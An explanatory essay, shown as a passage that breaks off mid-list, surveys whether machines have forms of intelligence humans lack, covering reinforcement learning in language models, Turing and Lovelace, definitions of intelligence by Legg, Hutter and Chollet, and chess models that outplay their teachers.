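# Whether Machines Show Any Form of Intelligence That Humans Have Not

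## The question and the systems it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, machines did these things worse than people. They have since overtaken the best human players at one board game after another, and in the autumn of 2026 mathematicians using AI settled hundreds of open problems, some of which specialists had failed to solve for generations. These results have sharpened the old question of whether machines show any form of intelligence that humans lack, or only reproduce human abilities, perhaps faster and on a larger scale.

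In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found in the proof "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. People who think machines only reproduce existing ideas can cite this result. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Keating's first impression was that this proof used something "completely different", which people who think machines do more than reproduce can cite in turn. It is weak evidence, both because it is a first impression and because a human mathematician worked on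 the proof. Much of the dispute is about where a machine's abilities come from.

### How the systems learn

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic loosely modeled on nerve cells. The input is a set of numbers representing a piece of text or a position on a board. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The final output represents a prediction or a move. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Training starts with random values for them and repeatedly changes them slightly in whichever direction improves the output, so engineers don't set them by hand.

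During training, the network develops internal representations, which are patterns of numbers that stand for things it has learned, such as the meaning of a word or a threat on a chessboard. Nobody designs these patterns, although the material from which training forms them may be entirely human, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for instance, researchers found a small set of patterns related to arithmetic inside a model, and the model's mathematical accuracy fell substantially when they switched the set off.

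A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 1.6 if that probability was 20 per cent and about 0.1 if it was 90 per cent. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

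The Chinese company DeepSeek has published how it trained its models, which makes them a convenient example, though the systems of late 2026 may differ in ways their makers have not disclosed. DeepSeek's researchers state in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that their base model, the model produced by next-token prediction, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without sleep would need more than 100,000 years to read them all. The company did not deliberately add machine-written text, but its researchers noticed that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The data also included much mathematics and computer code, with many worked solutions.

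Reinforcement learning, the second kind of training, strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers of language models first based the reward on human judges' preferences among answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the judges where a simple program can check the answer. The reward can be as crude as one for a correct answer and zero for anything else, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

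DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. As its researchers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they started from the base model and skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model copies worked examples. At each training step the program took 32 questions and had the model attempt each of them 16 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. It compared the final answers with the known ones, ran computer code against test cases, and gave a further reward for setting out the response in the required format. It did not grade the reasoning in between. It then measured each attempt against the others on the same question:

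advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format. If 4 are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. The method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, because if all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

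Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers had the model answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, its score reached 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's.

People supplied the questions, the means of checking the answers and the text used to train the base model, but they supplied no examples of reasoning at this second stage. Researchers disagree about how much that left for the machine to contribute. DeepSeek's team argues that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better methods that people would not use. In the supplement, however, the team also credits the many worked solutions the base model had already seen. Because of them, the base model can already produce plausible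 solutions, and reinforcement learning selects the good ones.

Some direct evidence favours the second account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level problems that a small model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it got each one right at least once. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were easy. A correct final number can also come from faulty working, so the test may somewhat overstate the original model's ability. The paper also found that longer training produced a real but modest gain in reasoning, much smaller than the gain from better formatting.

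*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning materially changed fewer than 3 per cent of token choices, and the token it promoted was always among the base model's five most likely. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can only sharpen a model's selection among things it could already do, but that conclusion is hasty. Suppose a proof requires an unlikely choice at twenty separate points, and the base model makes each of those choices one time in ten. It will find the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. A model that makes all twenty choices reliably has arguably gained an ability, even though the base model could already make each one. The review reports a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds,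 and may bring out new behaviour on problems near the limit of its competence.

The text that a language model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. Users of earlier models obtained one by showing the model worked examples or asking it to think step by step. R1-Zero's instructions asked for reasoning first and an answer second, but didn't specify how to reason. During training, its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, in which the model checked results and tried alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The model had learned its words from human text, but the reward gave it no incentive to keep reasoning as people do. Its chains of thought were hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. To make the reasoning of the successor model, R1, more human-like, DeepSeek used thousands of examples of conversational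 thinking and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

Self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, needs the least human input. The first moves are close to random. When one copy wins, training strengthens the choices that led to the win, and the slightly better player becomes the next opponent, so the opposition improves along with the learner. People have to supply the rules and the definition of a win, but no example games. However, few activities outside games have exact rules and an undisputed winner.

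Mathematics comes close to a game once a problem is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*, from July 2024, describes how Google's DeepMind applied methods from games to proofs. Its system AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, the company's game-playing program, and learned by trial and error, using Lean to check its proofs. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Humans contributed more here than in a game, because AlphaProof practised on about a million problems originally written in ordinary language, which another network had translated into Lean, often imperfectly.

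### Lovelace, Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

The suspicion that a machine can only give back what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to plan the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. The engineer Luigi Menabrea described the design in French in 1842, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. Ada Lovelace published an English translation the following year and added long notes. In the last note she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Its purpose was to make available what people already knew, though she allowed that recasting known truths in a form the engine could use might throw new light on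 them.

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed several versions of Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). On the original version, he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew of and had not shown that no machine could think for itself. Turing added that the Analytical Engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any of them can originate something, the engine could have too.

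Another version holds that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. If human originality also rests on teaching, then learning from human text does not by itself rule out originality in a language model. But this argument applies equally to machines and people, so it gives no reason to think that machines have something people lack.

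Turing answered the complaint that machines never take us by surprise by saying that they surprised him frequently. He thought the complaint rested on the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Board games show why he was right. The rules determine which strategies win, but a person can know the rules perfectly without knowing those strategies, and programs can discover them through self-play.

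Turing also proposed that engineers build a simple "child" program and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. He noted that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, their total number limits how much information the pupil can receive, so a teacher needs language as well. DeepSeek's figures support this point. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million graded answers (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each), while the earlier stage used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By that measure, nearly everything the model received from outside came from the text. The measure leaves out what a learner works out for itself from what it has received, which in self-play is almost everything it learns.

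Near the start of the paper, Turing raised the possibility that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection to his own test, the imitation game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a person. He set the objection aside, arguing that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. That was reasonable for his purpose, but the test rewards resemblance to people, so a machine with an unfamiliar way of thinking could do well only by hiding the difference.

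The proposal that gave the field its name also aimed for machines whose intelligence resembled that of humans. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to pursue the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped for machines that would solve problems "now reserved for humans". Such a project could succeed completely by reproducing only abilities that humans already have.

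The proposal also listed self-improvement among its topics. McCarthy and colleagues offered a conjecture, which they called incomplete, that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by an injection of randomness guided by intuition. R1-Zero's training is similar. Randomness makes the 16 attempts differ, and the reward provides the guidance in place of intuition, but only after an attempt is over.

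### The AI effect and the opposite mistake

When a machine solves a problem that once only humans could solve, people tend to stop regarding it as a test of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring feature of the field, and according to a well-known quip, AI is whatever nobody has done yet. Chess, the standard example, had long served as a stand-in for thinking, but it lost that standing soon after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. Turing's test also lost standing, and when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025, the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine intelligence in this way to preserve humanity's distinction.

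If the habit goes unchecked, no evidence could ever show that a machine has an ability humans lack, because people would dismiss each ability as mere computation once a machine displayed it. But some changes of mind about a test are justified. Deep Blue showed that very fast search, with some chess knowledge built in, is enough to beat a world champion. This discovery about chess gave people a good reason to stop treating skill at the game as a sign of general intelligence.

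The opposite mistake is to treat every surprising output as evidence of a new kind of mind. DeepSeek's researchers used the term "aha moment" for the point at which R1-Zero began to write "wait" and reconsider its working. But the base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, presumably including many passages in which someone stops and starts again, so the behaviour may have been less new than it looked.

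People could react to the Riemann proof with the same haste on a larger scale. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw this as the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. The article gives equal space to the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

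## What would count as a new form of intelligence

Whether a machine has a form of intelligence that people lack depends on what "new" means and which people it is compared with. A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't plan a wedding would be able to do something no mathematician has done, but would lack a skill most adults have. People arguing about AI often fail to separate these choices, so one side points to something new in one sense and the other replies that it isn't new in another.

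### Four kinds of novelty and three comparison groups

A **new result** is an output, such as a move, a design or a proof, that no person had produced before. This kind of novelty is the easiest to establish and the weakest. A long string of random digits is almost certainly new, and so is the product of two very large numbers. A new result becomes interesting when many capable people have tried to reach it and failed.

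A machine has a **new ability** if it succeeds at a kind of task that people fail at when they are tested fairly. A test is fair if people have the same information as the machine, enough practice and a reason to try.

A **new method** is a way of working out answers that people are not known to use. A machine can have a new method without a new ability if it reaches the same answers as people in an unfamiliar way. The answers alone rarely reveal the method, so the evidence has to come from inside the machine or from the kinds of mistakes it makes. People can't fully explain how they do things such as recognise a face, so they may already use a method that seems new in a machine.

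A **new mix of abilities** is a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no person or human group shows. Each ability in the mix may be ordinary.

A machine can be compared with one person, who has one lifetime and a small working memory. It can also be compared with organised humanity and its tools, such as libraries, telescopes and ordinary software. These tools exclude the machine being tested, because otherwise nothing it did could exceed what the group can do. A third comparison is with an imaginary human who has unlimited time, memory and stamina. Some philosophers hold that such a person could understand anything that can be understood.

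Suppose a program proves a new theorem by checking ten billion cases with school arithmetic, and can do nothing else. A person who checked one case a minute without sleeping would need about 19,000 years.

| Is there a new... | Compared with one person | Compared with organised humanity and its tools | Compared with a human with unlimited time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| result? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
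| ability? | Yes, life is too short | No, a programmer could write similar software | No, the person could check every case by hand |
| method? | No | No | No |
| mix of abilities? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this example, the comparison group affects only whether the ability counts as new. Whether the result is new depends on the historical record, and checking every case is an old method whoever uses it. The machine's mix of abilities is new whichever group it is compared with, because any person or group able to check the cases could also hold a conversation, which the machine cannot. But nearly every machine ever built has a mix of abilities that no person has, so a new mix is easy to achieve unless the abilities in it are broad.

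### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

People who disagree about which novelty matters often disagree about what intelligence is. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether it is a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game or a maze, and it sends back rewards that define the goal. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

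Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
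- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The weights fall quickly with complexity, from 1 in 1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit description to about 1 in a million for one with a 20-bit description. A reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment therefore adds about 920 times as much to an agent's score as a perfect reward in the more complex one.

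Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but the measure gives very little weight to environments as complex as chess, and Deep Blue fails in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation.

The formula has no term for humans and treats a human as just one more agent π. Υ is an absolute number, whereas an IQ score places a person relative to other people. Legg and Hutter don't know what a human would score. They suggest the score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They also allow that intelligence could come from capacities that humans don't have.

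By this definition, a machine could easily surpass people, even through abilities that people lack. But the definition doesn't allow for a new *form* of intelligence, because it puts every agent on the same scale, where two agents with entirely different strengths could get equal scores. How an agent works makes no difference either, since Legg and Hutter measure only how well it performs.

Nobody can settle the matter by calculating scores. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) exactly, so the universal intelligence measure (Υ) can only be approximated. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to build a practical test from such an approximation. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure description length. *Universal Intelligence* predicts that this would matter little for highly intelligent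 machines but concedes that the problem has no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor, on which all the weights depend.

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) nevertheless used this approach to argue that an agent combining the programs of 2020 would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. He gave no calculation, and even on his own account the answer may depend on whether the agent is compared with one person or with all of humanity.

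### Why Chollet does not count skill alone

The AI researcher Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is a product of intelligence and not intelligence itself. The two go together in people because nobody is born with a skill like chess. A strong player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A machine's builders can instead give it skill by writing their own knowledge into it, or by training it on so much data that a test of that skill contains hardly anything new.

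Chollet's example is a table that stores situations with good responses to them. For each new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its response. With enough entries, such a table could master any video game, but it could barely handle situations unlike those it had stored. When an engineer writes a program that solves one kind of IQ question, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer and thinks the program has no more of it than the paper on which someone writes out a proof.

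He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By this definition, a program that beats the world champion after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after fifty.

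On this definition, a brilliant move or a new proof does not show a new form of intelligence, or even much intelligence, unless we know what went into producing it. Chollet distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces, so the procedure that trains a network to play a game can be intelligent even though the finished network is only a record of the skill. This distinction is harder to draw for current language models, which can learn a new task from instructions and a few examples without further training. In 2019 he judged that neural networks could handle only situations close to their training data, but allowed that later methods might do better.

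Others doubt that efficiency is the whole of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their objection concerns computing resources, however, and their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from experience. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test built on the definition, compares the number of actions that machines and people need to solve an unfamiliar environment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

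Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He thinks researchers have to use human intelligence as the reference, because they can only meaningfully test tasks that matter to humans. But he doesn't treat human intelligence as a ceiling, and he lists tasks for which it is badly suited. People struggle to plan more than a few years ahead, to multiply ten-digit numbers and to reason about shapes in four dimensions. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the *longest* route.

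On this account, a machine could go beyond people by learning human tasks more efficiently or by learning tasks outside the human range. Only the second would give it a new ability. Chollet adds that people wouldn't recognise a system as intelligent if its tasks had no overlap with theirs.

### Beyond the human level

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) does measure AI systems against humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper grades a system's performance against adults who already have the skill in question. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of them, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The grades depend only on what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system gets no credit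 for using a new method. The researchers note, however, that progress in examining the inside of networks may one day make methods measurable.

"Superhuman" systems, at the top level, outperform every human. Examples include AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper also lists skills that humans lack and that a general system at this level might have, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. The label therefore covers two very different achievements, doing a human task better than anyone and doing something that people cannot do at all. The second is not clear-cut, because researchers can already decode some brain signals with software, so organised humanity has at least the beginnings of that ability.

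The scheme divides systems into narrow and general ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it. A later, related framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This list is useful for finding where machines fall short of people, but it doesn't cover abilities that people lack.

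In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, his term for a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Yampolskiy sums up the three as a faster human, a group of humans and something that does what humans can't.

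Speed alone does not make a new form of intelligence. A mind that did a year's research in an afternoon would only have thoughts that a person with unlimited time could also have. A collective superintelligence would extend something humans already have, since universities and companies pool the work of many minds. It could still be organised in a way that no human group can match, for instance if its members could copy one another's memories.

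The strongest candidate for a new form of intelligence is one of higher quality than ours. Bostrom compares the gap between such an intelligence and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. People can use complex language and make long-term plans, and a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to do either. A machine with such an advantage over humans would have a new ability, and probably a new method as well.

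In practice it can be hard to tell speed from quality. Yampolskiy suggests showing that a task is beyond people by estimating how fast a person can process the necessary information and checking whether 120 years would be enough. By that standard, the program that checks ten billion cases does something humans can't, although it differs from a patient clerk only in speed. Outperforming any single person therefore can't establish a difference of quality. The machine would have to do something that humanity couldn't do even by working together, and ideally there would be a reason to think that more time wouldn't help.

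### A single ladder or many kinds of mind

All the measures so far quantify how much of something a system has. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, instead wanted researchers to explore the variety of mental abilities and the designs that produce them. He saw no single line between things with minds and things without them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2022). The space of possible minds includes animals as well as machines. The AI researcher Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, adds extraterrestrial minds and forms of intelligence that evolution could have produced but never did.

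If human intelligence is one region of a large space of possible minds, we can ask whether a machine lies outside that region. But we would still need to decide how different a mind must be to count as a new kind. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many of them. On that view, almost any new program with a mind is a new mind, as is every human baby. Being a new mind is therefore not enough to be a new kind of mind. The size of the space is also no reason to think that a particular machine is far from us. Language models learn from human writing, which might keep them close to the human region even though their hardware is very different from a brain.

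*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) makes the best-known case against ranking minds on a single scale. Kelly challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. He says no scientific measure can do this, because each animal has its own combination of abilities. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but is much weaker than people at other things. He expects machines to have similarly uneven abilities. Birds inspired the inventors of aircraft, but the aircraft they built had propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. He thinks engineers will likewise invent ways of thinking that don't exist in nature, and he calls such machines "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

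Kelly's argument strongly supports taking new mixes of abilities seriously, but it doesn't justify his further claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If a machine were better than people in every dimension of thought, it would be smarter than they are no matter how one weighed the dimensions. Kelly replies that engineering always involves trade-offs and that no single machine will do everything better than people. That is a prediction, and it is harder to defend now than in 2017, when no program could handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a single language model does today. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, also found his case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

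A single scale of intelligence works fairly well among humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chollet uses physical fitness to explain why this doesn't extend to other minds. Good runners are likely to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups too, so one could speak of a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person can't survive on the surface of Venus. A scale derived from differences between people can't show how people compare with something built differently.

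### A calculator, a bat, a chimpanzee and a company

A pocket calculator instantly multiplies ten-digit numbers, which almost nobody can do in their head. Kelly calls it "a genius in math". Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level zero, "No AI", and Chollet would credit its skill to the engineers. Legg and Hutter's measure would give the calculator a score close to zero, for the same reason it gives Deep Blue a low one. The case against Kelly's view is stronger. Anyone with a pencil can multiply the same numbers, and beating unaided memory can't be enough for a new form of intelligence, because by that standard a notebook would come close to having one.

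Bats find insects in the dark by making calls, mostly too high for people to hear, and listening for the echoes. People working together have built sonar, which does something similar, and some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues, though with much coarser results. Unlimited time and memory wouldn't help someone who couldn't hear the bat's echoes, so a fair comparison has to give that person the echoes in another form, perhaps as a chart. A patient person could then work out where the insect had been, but too slowly to catch it. Most of the bat's advantage seems to come from its ears and its speed. It may also have a method that people lack, since its brain turns echoes into positions without deliberate calculation.

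Having the same information is not always enough, however. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a surgeon inserts a device that permanently and randomly shuffles the million or so nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain. Every signal would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as others do, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the brain's wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A neural network whose design does not depend on that arrangement would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled images. Nobody has done the experiment on a person, but it illustrates what a new ability would involve: a machine would succeed at a task that people fail at despite having all the information and a lifetime of practice.

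A dispute about chimpanzees showed why comparisons between species need to account for practice. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published a memory test in which numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got roughly 80 per cent of the trials right, and university students about 40 per cent. Ayumu had practised far more than the students, though the gap at first looked like evidence that chimpanzees had a kind of memory that humans had lost or never had. Two years later the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people given extensive practice matched Ayumu's accuracy.

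Their result undermines the claim of a new ability, though it leaves open whether chimpanzees and people use the same method. The same problem arises with machines, on a much larger scale. Nobody lives long enough to read all the text used to train a language model, so people can't get equal practice. Researchers can only look for tasks that are equally unfamiliar to people and machines, which is what Chollet recommends.

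A large company can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. Chollet observes that companies, markets and science as an institution meet widely accepted definitions of intelligence, but that people don't call them intelligent because they don't seem human enough. He also thinks that pooling people makes their intelligence only incrementally more general. A company produces new results and has abilities that one person lacks. Such groups may even have new methods, since a market can arrive at a price that none of the traders worked out.

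If machines count as a new form of intelligence because of what they achieve together, then companies count too, and AI is only the latest of several new forms, some of which appeared long before computers. The natural reason to exclude companies is that people do all the thinking inside them, but that would also exclude a thousand copies of a language model that each reasoned as a person does, however much they achieved together. To count the machines but not the company, one has to find an ability or method that the machines themselves have and the people in the company don't.

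## The argument that machines only reproduce human abilities

Many people think that machines have no ability or method of their own, because everything a machine can do came from people in the first place. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's competence comes from human data.
2. A learner cannot exceed its source.
3. A model's outputs therefore copy or recombine human work.
4. Recombining human work, or doing it faster, is not a new form of intelligence.

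Hardly anyone defends all four in this bare form, and the people who come closest put their weight on different steps.

### Parrots, libraries and fast searchers

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its best-known slogan. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The claim is mainly about meaning, so a model that produced a correct proof would not by itself refute it, because Bender and her colleagues could reply that the model did not understand the proof.

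*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) classes language models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which pass on what people have already found out. It says that children also imitate, but that they discover new things by acting on the world and seeing what happens. In one test, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults usually saw that the teapot would work. The language models of the time were nearly as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but worse at choosing the useful one. That result predates models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and the paper's subtitle says only that models cannot do this "yet".

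Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) extended the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* by comparing models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use, such as a price or a category. They consider it a mistake to think of a model as an agent with its own intelligence. But markets may do something that none of their traders can, so the comparison doesn't settle whether models have a form of intelligence that humans lack.

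In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that it is a mistake to compare a machine with one person. They argue that human intelligence is collective and rooted in bodily experience, while AI is "narrow, derivative and dependent on human input". They add that ten languages account for about 80 per cent of online content, so even the human data represent only a small part of humanity. However, their point about collective intelligence also counts against the second premise. If a group can outperform its most capable member, as they note, a model that learns from the writing of a whole group might do so too.

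A more popular version of the argument, which needs no theory of language or culture, says that machines only find answers sooner. On this view, people have explored chess for centuries, a computer explores it faster, and once the computer has found a winning strategy, people can study it, see why it works and adopt it. People often can do this, but most people who can follow a difficult proof could never have found it, so understanding an answer afterwards doesn't show that they would have reached it with more time.

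### How a model can outplay its teachers

Experiments have shown that the second premise is false. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of human chess games. The models never received the rules, a view of the board or a reward for winning. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against a conventional chess program at three levels of difficulty. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from.

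A model that predicts human players' moves can play better than those players. Suppose a position offers 13 plausible moves, and each player finds the best one 40 per cent of the time. The players' other choices are spread evenly over the remaining 12 moves, at 5 per cent each. A model that predicts these players perfectly will give the best move a probability of 40 per cent and every other move 5 per cent. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it plays as well as the players do, but if it always picks the most probable move, it finds the best one every time.

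Taking the most probable move amounts to holding a vote. If ten of these players voted, the best move would win outright about 80 per cent of the time, and with a hundred voters it would almost always win. Voting produces better moves without any player improving, because the correct votes all go to the same move while the mistaken ones are spread over different moves.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the best move in the example rises from 40 to 84 per cent, and at 0.25 to 99.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every teacher contributes equally in every situation, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat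 the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The second premise is therefore true of a model that imitates faithfully. The chess models beat their teachers only at low temperatures, where they copied the players' most common moves and left out the occasional blunders. The benefit came largely from a few positions in which a blunder would have done serious damage.

Voting fails when many players make the same mistake. If 40 per cent find the best move but 45 per cent make the same wrong one, a model at low temperature will play the wrong move every time and do worse than the players. Voting also misses a brilliant move that only one player in a hundred would see. Finally, it needs players who differ from one another. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games it learned from were too uniform.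 Random blunders may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that this effect is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. It removes errors and adds no ideas. But there are other ways to surpass one's teachers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

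- **Denoising** is the voting just described. The researchers built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew only 20 per cent of it and filled the gaps with random errors. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.
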